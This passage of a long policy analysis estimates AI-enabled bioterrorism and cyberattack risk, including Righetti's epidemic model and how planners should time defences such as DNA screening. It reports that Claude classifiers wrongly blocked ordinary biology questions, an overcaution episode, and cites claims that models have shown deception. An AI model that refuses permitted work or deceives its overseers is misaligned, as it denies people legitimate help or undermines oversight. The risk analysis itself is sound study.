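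Rivals can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse much of this work, which leaves rivals few such answers to copy. If so, refusals may lengthen the lag as well as stop individual users.

Falling costs let more people use a capability once it is available. AISI estimates that a long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make about 70 times as many attempts with V4-Pro as with Opus 4.5, though each would be less likely to succeed.

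The largest open-weight models are still hard to run privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each, while a top gaming graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes. Most users would have to rent servers from companies that might notice abuse. This obstacle may not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best closed models within a year. If that trend continues and cyber skills spread as quickly as general ability, a home computer could run a model comparable to Mythos Preview by April 2027.

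Stealing a model's weights can give the thief its capabilities without any lag. A state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so the capability might reach one dangerous user without becoming widely available. Better security at AI companies reduces this risk but doesn't delay a rival that trains its own model.

Developers can also leave hazardous material out of a model's training data, so that people who remove the model's safeguards learn less from it. This delays wide availability more in fields where the material is specialised and hard to replace. It probably works better for biology than for hacking, because hacking draws on the same programming skills that developers want their models to have.

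### Biology and tools that start open

No one appears to have published a measurement of how long dangerous biological capabilities take to spread from closed to open-weight AI models. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns that its results don't support inferences about other capabilities. Measuring the lag for biology would require giving both kinds of model the same tests, ideally ones in which novices use the models in a laboratory.

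A rough substitute is the time open-weight models took to match the general ability of the closed models that prompted the 2025 declarations. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.4 on Epoch AI's index, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored 145.8 64 days later, in July 2025. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the first open-weight model to pass it appears to have been Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. The margins of error are several points wide, so either interval could be wrong by months. General ability is also a poor guide to whether a model can help someone with laboratory work.

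If Opus 4 and GPT-5 had crossed the novice threshold, wide access to that capability would have begun between July 2025 and April 2026. This is less alarming because novices gained little from those two models in Active Site's trial.

Many biological design tools are open source from the day of release, so their capabilities often become widely available almost immediately. Staged access can't slow the spread of a tool that is already public, so any time to prepare has to come from forecasting what the next tool will do, or from the shortage of people who can operate these tools.

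## How many people would attempt mass harm

Even when many people can use a dangerous capability, a catastrophe follows only if someone tries to cause one. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 89,000 people could already make a known virus and overcome the practical obstacles to releasing it, with a 90% interval from 23,000 to 405,000. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has started an epidemic. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people would want to start one, and there is little good evidence on this because so few have tried.

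### The historical record

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale and had money and trained scientists. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its members tried and failed to make biological weapons, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, and then turned to the nerve agent sarin. They killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. Their attack on the Tokyo subway the next year killed 13 people according to the Financial Times and 14 according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The cult's original plan could have killed hundreds or even thousands, but its members carried it out badly.

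In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax for the US Army and died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, Ivins had the expertise that Aum lacked, but anthrax does not spread from person to person. Righetti cites a count in which terrorist attacks with biological agents killed only nine people between 1970 and 2019.

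Several researchers have also counted attempts that never led to an attack. W. Seth Carus, who compiled a history of bioterrorism, found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists who were interested in biological weapons, and eight of them acquired one. A larger database covers attempts by non-state groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Righetti gives these totals:

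| Attempts in the database | Total | Obtained a weapon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Involving biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| By individuals, involving biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

"Obtained a weapon" is a much weaker criterion than having killed someone with it. Most of the 48 individuals in the last row sought toxins, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread between people. Over about 30 years, only 13 sought anything else.

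### What the counts miss

Public records could miss many cases, because someone who spends a month on a plot and gives up may never be noticed, and American police have no general duty to report the plots they foil. For example, the public record contains about eight American incidents this century involving ricin, a plant toxin, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin, which is at least 30 times the rate of recorded incidents.

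Failed attempts are easier to overlook than successful ones, so reporting bias makes attempts look rarer and more successful than they are. These two errors partly cancel when a forecaster multiplies the number of attempts by the success rate to estimate the number of successes. They matter much more when estimating what AI could change, because many hidden failures would mean many people whom better advice might help to succeed.

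As with cyberattacks, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the annual risk. If the risk of a deliberate epidemic were 1% a year, there would still be a 74% chance of going 30 years without one.

Expert forecasts have not settled how many people would attempt mass harm. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No attack on the scale they seem to have feared took place, although insurgents in Iraq did add chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007. This one outcome does not show that the forecast was a failure, as people often describe it, because events that a perfect forecaster rates at 50% fail to happen half the time. It does suggest that such estimates deserve little trust without a longer record.

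### Righetti's model

Righetti tries to do better by dividing the risk into six quantities that researchers can argue about separately. The model covers attacks by one to five people who are not under the direction of a state or terrorist organisation. It counts an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a tenth of the threshold in the expert surveys. For each group of potential attackers:

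annual chance of an epidemic ≈ A × L × O × R × E

A is the number of people in the group, L the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, O the share of those who would also succeed outside one, R the share who would try in a given year, and E the chance that a release starts an epidemic. Adding up the groups gives the total risk, and multiplying that by D, the average number of deaths in an epidemic, gives expected deaths per year.

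Righetti then asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds. One is a trial in which AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza. The other is an exercise in which a panel of security specialists rates graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The table shows the main inputs, with an arrow where AI changes one:

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
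|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: success in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: success outside it | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Righetti estimates the number of potential actors from American education statistics, which show about 2,600 people a year earning PhDs in the relevant laboratory fields. He multiplies this by 16 year groups (fewer than a full working life, because older cohorts were smaller and their skills have aged), by 0.6 to count only those who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives about 87,000, which he rounds up and then raises to 150,000 after checking other sources. The estimate is one of the better-supported inputs, but its uncertainty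 still spans 40,000 to 400,000.

Experts disagree strongly about how likely would-be attackers are to succeed in the laboratory. Some told Righetti that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online help. Much depends on how long people persist. From past terrorist plots, surveys and studies of dieters, he infers that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would continue to three months, 16% to six and 8% to a year.

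In the survey he draws on, the median forecast for a science graduate was a 0.8% chance of success after three months and a 7% chance after a year. Together, these figures imply that nearly two-thirds of successes would come from the few people willing to spend at least a year. Participants in Active Site's trial had eight weeks and simpler tasks, so their success rates of 5–7% do not contradict a figure of 1% for the whole job.

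An attacker who can make a virus in a well-equipped laboratory might still be caught, fail to get materials or botch the release. Righetti found no direct data on the chance of operational success, so he used rough comparisons. An attacker with a 70% chance of overcoming each of four obstacles would have a 24% chance of overcoming them all. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 elaborate heists, but only two of 32 known plots against American presidents since the Second World War even injured the target. Righetti raised the estimate for novices because a novice who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable.

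The numbers in this row are success rates, although the report's summary tables label them as the share of people who "would still be caught". In the detailed table, 33,000 PhDs succeed in the laboratory, and 65% of them is about 22,000, the number who succeed at both stages. According to the text, PhDs should also overcome these obstacles more easily than novices, so their higher figure must be a success rate.

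The novices' figure is less clear, since the report gives it as 26% in some places, 33% in others and 50% in the text. Taking the label literally would barely change the estimate of today's risk, because PhDs would look less dangerous and everyone else more dangerous. But it would make the estimated risk with AI help about three-quarters too high, because most of the added attackers are novices.

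Many viruses would not spread well enough to cause an epidemic, and an attacker might choose one of them. Righetti puts the chance that a release causes an epidemic at about 20%, with a range of 10–40%, and gives few reasons because a fuller explanation could help attackers. He bases the average toll of 2.5 million deaths on natural epidemics. Most of his sources put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million, but it depends heavily on very rare disasters. Leaving out events that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

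### How rare the intention is

The weakest input is R, the share of people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to turn a virus into a weapon. Righetti calls it the radicalisation rate. Almost nobody has done this, so he compares it with other rare and violent acts. His appendix expresses them as one event per so many person-years, where one person-year is one person living for one year:

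| Comparison | One event per | How he uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots who crash deliberately | 3 million pilot-years | Epidemic terrorism should be at least ten times rarer |
| American mass shootings | 12 million (66 million for public ones) | At least ten times rarer |
| Individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins | 100 million | Close to a best guess |
| Plots to assassinate an American president | 400 million | Close to a best guess |
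| Past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic agent | 450 million | Probably a little more common than this |
| Americans with beliefs that might justify an epidemic | 2.1 billion | Probably an underestimate |

The database has 13 individuals who sought biological agents, and about half of those whose education is known had at least a first degree. Spread over some 21 million science graduates and 30 years, that is about one case per 100 million person-years.

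The estimate from extreme beliefs is much more speculative. Righetti compares the size of misanthropic and apocalyptic internet forums with that of more mainstream ones, and infers that perhaps 450,000 Americans hold views whose extreme versions could justify causing an epidemic. He then applies to that group the rate at which supporters of other violent causes act on their beliefs. The method leaves out anyone who acts without an ideology, and forum membership is a poor measure of belief because many people post these views as a joke.

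He also had a survey in which experts and superforecasters estimated the rate directly. Their estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude, and two people answered one in 1,000, which he calls absurd. He reasonably gives the survey less weight than the historical comparisons.

The report's final rates are higher than most of these comparisons suggest. Its rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, or one per 33 million person-years, would make epidemic terrorism twice as common as public mass shootings in the United States, although the report argues that it should be at least ten times rarer. Its rate for PhDs, 0.3 per million, is about the rate at which pilots crash deliberately.

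Part of the explanation may be an error in the main table, which records 32 presidential plots per 400 million person-years, whereas the appendix has one. The appendix is right, since 175 million adults over nearly 80 years come to about 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in that time is roughly one per 400 million. The main table therefore overstates the frequency of such plots about 32-fold. The appendix's estimate is that one person in a billion would seriously pursue epidemic terrorism each year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The central estimate is one-thirtieth of the model's rate for science graduates.

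Underreporting could explain some of the difference. If the model's rates apply across each whole group, two to three people a year worldwide spend a month or more on an epidemic weapon. The database contains 13 individuals in 30 years, or about one every two and a half years. For the model's rates to be right, the true number would have to be six times the recorded one, with most cases missing from the database. That is plausible if ricin plots are undercounted by a factor of 30.

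### From 0.15% to 1% a year

Righetti ran the model 100,000 times, drawing each input from its range of uncertainty. In the model, the AI help raised the median annual chance of an epidemic sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, and median expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. With the AI help, about 99 years out of 100 would have no deaths and the other would have an enormous number.

Multiplying the rounded inputs does not give exactly the same results, but it shows where the risk comes from:

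| | Without the AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Release by a biology PhD | 0.60% a year | 1.21% a year |
| Release by a science or engineering graduate | 0.20% | 4.36% |
| Release by anyone else | 0.07% | 1.32% |
| All releases | 0.87% | 6.88% |
| Epidemic (20% of releases) | 0.17% | 1.4% |

Experts account for about 70% of the risk today but less than a fifth of it with AI help. Graduates without specialist training gain the most from AI, and there are far more of them than experts.

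About two-fifths of the final risk depends on the assumption that easier attacks would tempt more people. If the share of people who try had stayed the same, the final risk would have been 0.8% instead of 1.4%. The second threshold, help with attack plans, does not visibly raise the estimate. Righetti leaves O unchanged because he assumes that better planning would roughly offset the lower average ability of the new attackers.

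The result is also very sensitive to the rate of intent, which is disputed. If the appendix's rate of one in a billion applies to everyone without a biology PhD, and AI doubles that rate, the result of the rounded calculation rises from 0.12% to 0.30%, or about two and a half times instead of eight. Most of that increase comes from AI making experts more successful.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1% a year without the AI help and 0.6% with it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web summary of the report, gives these medians as Righetti's own estimates. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. For several inputs, one reviewer's range did not overlap with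 another's.

The formula for cumulative risk turns these annual figures into a forecast for a decade:

| Estimate | Ten-year risk without the AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's median | 1.5% | 10% |
| Low end of his 90% interval | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| High end of his 90% interval | 13% | 74% |
| Reviewers' median | 1.0% | 5.8% |

The same unknowns, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, affect both columns, so if the true figure for one is near the low end of its interval, the other probably is too. The overlap between the two intervals therefore does not mean that AI might make no difference.

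A forecaster who needs a single probability should also average the risk over the possible rates instead of taking the median. The average is higher because the possible rates extend much further above the median than below it. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, as Righetti assumes for many of the inputs, the average ten-year risk is about 3% without the AI help and 18% with it.

The larger figures apply only once AI has crossed both thresholds, and no published trial, including Active Site's, has shown an effect that large in the laboratory. Counting the 10% from OpenAI's and Anthropic's declarations in 2025 would therefore be a mistake.

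Righetti also considers AI that helps discover more dangerous viruses, as design tools might eventually do. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year.

### Whether AI would bring skill and motive together

Dario Amodei argues in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could give people with a motive for mass harm the skill they have lacked. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions became easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it". On this view, the world has been safe partly because people with the patience and talent to earn a biology PhD rarely want to commit mass murder.

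The model somewhat supports the argument if the attack really is easy. If everyone in the three groups could succeed, and people tried at the rates in the main table, an epidemic would occur roughly every two years. Even at the appendix's rate of one in a billion, one would occur about every 23 years. Among 220 million people, a low base rate of intent would not prevent an attack for long.

Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, replies that having the skills to use a biological weapon does not necessarily make someone want to. Transformer notes that the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people a year to PhD level in biology and biomedical science, yet attacks remain extremely rare. This is good evidence about experts but much weaker evidence about the people Amodei has in mind, who want to kill but lack the skill.

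In the same article, David Manheim, who founded an organisation that studies long-term risks, argues that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people have no wish to commit it. Those who do often want publicity or political change, and a bomb or a gun can achieve that with far less work.

A contagious disease may also kill the attacker's own supporters. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists to weapons that do not spread, such as chemicals and anthrax, and that the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made either group more interested in biology. Lone attackers may worry less about contagion, because they have fewer allies to protect. Some have belonged to movements that regard human extinction as desirable.

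One recent case fits both sides of the argument. In 2025, a man who objected to human reproduction bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and killed himself in the explosion. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He chose a bomb even though he had access to AI and the kind of ideology that could justify an epidemic.

People who say that most attackers give up early are probably right as well, but this does less to weaken Amodei's case than it first seems to. Righetti gives an example with ten would-be attackers, of whom eight will spend one month on the project and two will spend three. One month gives a 10% chance of success and three months gives 50%:

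successes = 8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8

If AI let people do three months' work in one, all ten would have a 50% chance and five would succeed. The number of successes would nearly triple without anyone becoming more determined, because a lack of persistence protects the public only while the work takes a long time.

Easier attacks might also attract people who would never have considered them otherwise. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has little reason to start, but AI could reduce the work and raise the odds. News coverage of attacks could also attract people, since some studies suggest that reports of suicides and public shootings lead to imitation. The September 11 attacks show the danger of relying too much on the past. According to the official inquiry, al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan because of its scale and complexity.

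The disagreement is therefore mostly about how easy an attack would become. The sceptics have the better evidence for the models of mid-2025, because those models did not make the laboratory work easy. But their argument is based on people's present choices, which depend partly on how difficult biological weapons are. The argument will be less reassuring if a later trial shows that models help novices a lot.

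### Groups and states

The model leaves out Aum Shinrikyo because the cult had more than five people working on its weapons. Rose Hadshar, whose research Righetti used, reviewed groups that had pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons between 1970 and 2024. She judged that Aum would have had a strong interest in an epidemic agent if the technology had been within reach, and that six other groups might have.

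These cases allow a rough estimate. One group in 55 years is a rate of 1.8% a year. An earlier assessment gave somewhat capable groups a 40–50% chance of making such a weapon, and the model gives a release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic:

1.8% × 45% × 20% ≈ 0.16% a year

That would roughly double the model's risk without the AI help. Counting all seven groups would give 1.1% a year, which is probably far too high because it treats six doubtful cases as serious attempts. Even the lower figure doesn't account for the chance that police find the group first, and it is based on about even odds of technical success, although Aum, the one strong case, failed.

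AI might help groups in different ways from individuals. A group may already have money and scientists but make poor decisions, as Aum did when it released sarin in Tokyo. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of such weapons less well than the laboratory side, which is also the focus of most tests of AI models. A model could therefore become useful to a group like Aum without scoring higher on the tests that developers watch most closely.

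At least one armed group already uses chatbots for conventional violence. The Financial Times reports that University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 found that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used several companies' models for combat operations, explosive device design and propaganda. This is evidence that terrorists will adopt AI readily, and it fits the view that they will mostly use it to improve the weapons they already know.

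States have far greater resources, and some have used biological or chemical weapons. Rhodesia's government killed hundreds of African nationalists with such weapons in the 1970s. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on its biological programme and the United States about $700 million. Iraq, however, spent only about $80 million, not much more than Aum spent on all its weapons. Because many states can already make dangerous pathogens, Righetti expects AI to change less for them than for novices.

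His reasoning is sound for known viruses but less so for new ones. Anthropic has said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and states have the most resources. We have no useful base rate for how often a government would deliberately start an epidemic, so a forecaster can only add a separate, very uncertain allowance for it and should treat the model's total as a minimum.

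### Disclosed attempts to misuse Claude

AI companies may be able to see intentions that terrorism databases never record. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks. Some people read the disclosure as evidence that the danger had arrived, and it added to the debate over whether to slow AI development.

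Five cases are hard to turn into a rate. Hiding a location is suspicious, but people also do it because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their country, and some legitimate researchers study how pathogens become more dangerous. Asking a chatbot for help also takes much less commitment than the month of work that defines an attempt in the model. But if even one of the five was seriously trying to cause an epidemic, that would add substantially to the historical record of 13 individuals in 30 years.

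The disclosure would be more useful if developers regularly published how many such users they found, over what period and among how many accounts. Researchers could then see whether the number was rising as models improved. They could also check how many users came back after a refusal, which would give some evidence of persistence. These figures would help estimate R, the input that historical research has done least to settle, although they would miss anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

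## How the choice of date changes planning

Governments can't wait for better figures on how many people would attempt mass harm, because some defences take years to build. A planner who dates the danger from the arrival of AGI may start building the same defence decades later than one who dates it from a hazardous capability.

### The latest starting date

A defence against misuse has to be working by the time many people can use the dangerous capability. Work on it must therefore begin by:

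latest start = crossing date + diffusion lag − time needed to build the defence

Suppose a project takes 24 months and must finish by the time open-weight models match the first dangerous closed model. Recent measurements suggest a lag of four to seven months for cyber operations, so the project has to start 17 to 20 months before the closed model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. If Mythos Preview crossed a cyber threshold on 7 April 2026, the project should have started between August and November 2024, more than a year before OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

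A planner who wants the same defence ready for AGI counts back from the expected date of AGI instead. With the Metaculus median of about 2033, the project would start in 2031 and finish about six years after the capability became widely available. With the expert panel's median of 2050, it would start in 2048 and finish about 23 years too late. Someone who expected AGI at the end of 2026 would have started at roughly the right time, so planning around AGI does little harm if the expected date is early enough.

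Nobody knows the crossing date, so a planner who counts back from the median date will have the defence ready too late half the time. Suppose the crossing is equally likely to come at any point in the next four years and the lag is four months. A 24-month project that starts today will be ready in time if the crossing is at least 20 months away, which has a 58% chance. Waiting a year for better evidence lowers that chance to 33%.

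### Which defences can wait for proof

Quick defences can wait until a model has demonstrably crossed a threshold. A planner can afford to wait if:

time needed to build the defence ≤ diffusion lag − time needed to confirm the crossing

OpenAI took about a month to confirm GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. With a lag of four to seven months, that leaves three to six months, which may be enough to fix known flaws but not to replace a hospital's old computers.

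Active Site's biology trial took eight months from its first session to its results. Nobody has measured the lag in biology, but if it is also four to seven months, a defence started only after such results would arrive one to four months late, even if it took no time to build. Planners therefore have to act on forecasts and early warnings, some of which will be wrong. RAND's Sella Nevo told Hindustan Times that there is still time to build preventive infrastructure.

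### If-then commitments

Many AI companies already plan by capability. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describes their approach as "if-then commitments". If a model has a particular capability, the developer must have particular protections in place, and will delay deployment until it does if necessary.

People can support such a commitment without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) makes this point about major AI risks in general, since people only have to agree that certain situations would call for certain protections. At the time, three developers had published relatively detailed frameworks of this kind and sixteen companies had said they would produce similar ones. Anterola and colleagues cite a later METR count of twelve published policies, of which nine had capability thresholds, nine had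 conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

A developer that starts late on safeguards can hold its model back until they are ready. A government that is late with a vaccine programme usually can't delay every company that might release a dangerous model, so it has to start building before any model reaches the threshold. A government's if-then commitment therefore needs an earlier trigger, such as a model that comes close to the threshold.

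Agreeing on the response in advance can also save time. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* describes a blueprint, proposed by prominent researchers, that matches candidate policies to possible conditions, including specific capabilities and demonstrated harms. Legislators would still have to pass the policy, but they would not have to invent it after the warning.

### Official forecasts and legal definitions

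The European Union asks developers to forecast their own progress. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

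A government could use such an estimate directly in the scheduling rule. If a company expected to reach the next biological tier in 12 to 24 months, the latest start for a two-year defence would be between eight months ago and seven months from now. The government would then have good reason to start immediately.

It is unclear how well the request for estimated dates has worked. Companies give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but may publish only a summary, so outsiders may never be able to see or score the estimates. Companies also have reasons to be vague, because a precise date reveals commercial plans and might invite restrictions. OpenAI published its June 2025 warning only 29 days before it treated a model as High in biology. Even with a further lag of four to seven months, that leaves five to eight months to prepare, far too little for a two-year project.

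California's and New York's laws define the harm to prevent in deaths, injuries and dollars. Planners can use these definitions to judge how large an event to prepare for, but to decide when to start, they also have to work out which capability would make the harm likely and when a model might have it.

### The American rules on DNA orders

Two government decisions from late 2026 show how long the work can take. The American decision concerns companies that make DNA to order. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists showed the danger in 2002 by synthesising poliovirus, and private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s. The federal government and companies then took a series of reactive steps.

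Concern about AI sped up federal policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* traces the first federal purchasing requirement to an executive order of October 2023. In April 2024, the White House published a framework partly to manage the risks of AI in synthetic biology, and gave agencies 180 days to apply it to the research they fund. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), records that an executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

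The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that print it, from certified suppliers that screen orders and check customers. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. It will therefore be in full force in October 2027, 29 months after the order.

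Rules that take full effect in October 2027 are in time for a crossing no earlier than March 2027 if the lag is seven months, or June 2027 if it is four. If the White House had met its deadline and used the same 340 days, the rules would have taken full effect in July 2026, and those cutoffs would have been December 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic judges that the novice crossing falls between May 2025 and some time in 2026, so rules that met the deadline might just have been early enough.

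Even October 2027 is too early to expect protection against most novices, because they would not be spending federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that suppliers may choose to screen every customer, but the policy does not require it. NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market early in its next term, which begins in January 2027, and to give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. On that schedule, the rules would arrive in early 2028 at the earliest.

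An official start date can also pass before anyone is ready. On 2 October, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised for a standard due to change on 13 October. The change would require companies to look for sequences with dangerous functions as well as those that resemble known threats. The new policy depends heavily on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the agency will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

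*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum behind screening to bipartisan support, industry backing and biosecurity incidents. None of these depends on an AGI forecast, but they can change for reasons that have little to do with AI's progress, which makes it hard to predict how long the next set of rules will take.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

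The British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in late October 2026 and promised it £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, mostly in credits for using their models. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's description, says the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The description gives no date for the lab's opening or first results. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that details of the lab's operations have yet to emerge.

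Britain had announced a much slower project sixteen months earlier, on 24 June 2025, when the government said it would spend £1 billion on a National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey. Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm* says the centre should begin operating in the 2033–34 financial year.

| Project | Ordered or announced | Start | Full delivery | Earliest crossing it is in time for |
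|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on DNA orders | May 2025 | November 2026 | October 2027 | March to June 2027 |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | October 2026 | No date given | No date given | March to June 2028, if it takes two years |
| UK National Biosecurity Centre | June 2025 | 2033–34 | No later date given | September 2032 to November 2033 |

The last column assumes a lag of four to seven months. The National Biosecurity Centre would be ready in good time for AGI in 2050 and at about the right time for AGI in 2033, but several years late for a novice crossing in 2025 or 2026. It would still be useful, since its work includes natural outbreaks and animal diseases, but Britain needs something else in the meantime. The lab could help if it delivers quickly. Credits and access to models should be available almost immediately, but hiring scientists and testing a vaccine will take much longer.

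The scheduling rule gives the latest date a government can start work on a defence without leaving the public unprotected for a while. A government that has missed that date should usually still start as soon as possible, because a late defence reduces the risk in every year after it arrives.

### False alarms and the price of delay

Planning by capability will sometimes lead governments to spend money too soon, and the cost of doing so depends on what they buy. A vaccine laboratory is useful in a natural epidemic even if AI never helps a terrorist, while a system built only to detect AI-assisted attacks might be wasted. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers DNA screening necessary but insufficient, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness because they help whatever the cause of a pandemic.

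An invented example compares the two errors. Suppose the government opens a £100 million laboratory, which costs £20 million a year to run, five years earlier than it otherwise would. At 4% interest, paying for it early costs about £22 million, and the extra running costs are £100 million, for a total of £122 million, or roughly $160 million. Suppose also that human-caused outbreaks have an expected cost of $2 billion a year, equivalent to a 0.2% annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Opening early then pays for itself if the laboratory reduces that risk by about 1.6% over those five years.

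Whether a laboratory could do that is uncertain, and the $2 billion covers outbreaks unrelated to AI. The losses would also fall on the whole world, while British taxpayers would pay most of the cost. A government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens could reasonably wait longer, even if starting now would be better for the world as a whole.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends that companies treat risk management as they treat their products, by releasing early versions and improving them, in answer to the complaint that thresholds are too uncertain to act on. This makes sense for a field with so little experience, but repeated revision can also weaken a commitment, and critics might say this of Anthropic's narrower threshold for expert uplift. Companies could reduce the problem by reporting whether a model meets the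 old wording as well as the new.

### Fatigue after quiet crossings

People may stop taking capability thresholds seriously if models keep crossing them and nothing terrible happens. A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low, but people who judge warnings by their outcomes would probably call these warnings false alarms.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions that people might have set in 2020 for pausing AI development. They include a model appearing deceptive or pretending to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have already shown signs of deception and have now met, or nearly met, every condition on the list, so companies should pause as if they had committed to do so.

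The argument is useful for checking whether people have gradually lowered their standards. It is less convincing as a rule for action, because people in 2020 knew much less about how such behaviour would appear and how dangerous it would be. Some of their conditions might have been too strict, and others might have missed the most important dangers. A planner can avoid part of the problem by writing down, before a crossing, which later measurements would justify relaxing the response, and these should not include a few quiet years.

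### Lost research

Precautions can also slow the research that would protect people. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions. In August 2026 an update cut those mistaken blocks by about 85%, and the next month the company began giving vetted life scientists more access, according to Hindustan Times.

Some of the legitimate questions that were blocked probably concerned vaccines and treatments, so a precaution against biological attacks can delay defences against them. But most were blocked because the classifiers were imprecise, and Anthropic made such errors less common within months while keeping its precautions. This supports improving safeguards more than it supports waiting until AGI to adopt them.

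### Different dates for different risks

The most serious objection to planning by capability is that governments may prepare for biological threats and cyberattacks but neglect loss of control, or a danger nobody has listed. Planners can answer this objection by using a different date for each risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching the timing of action to the evidence in each field. Security measures would follow dangerous capabilities, help for workers could follow observed job losses, and investment in innovation would continue regardless of forecasts.

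The scheduling rule gives very different answers for a two-year project against each risk:

| Risk | Date to plan from | Lag | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on company networks with modern protections | September 2026 | 4–7 months | January to April 2025 |
| Novices using known biological agents | May 2025 to late 2026 | 4–7 months, by assumption | September 2023 to mid-2025 |
| Worse pathogens from design tools | 2030, for illustration | None if the tool is open source | 2028 |
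| Loss of control | 2027, the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher | None | 2025 |
| Dangers that require AGI | 2050, the expert panel's median | None, by assumption | 2048 |

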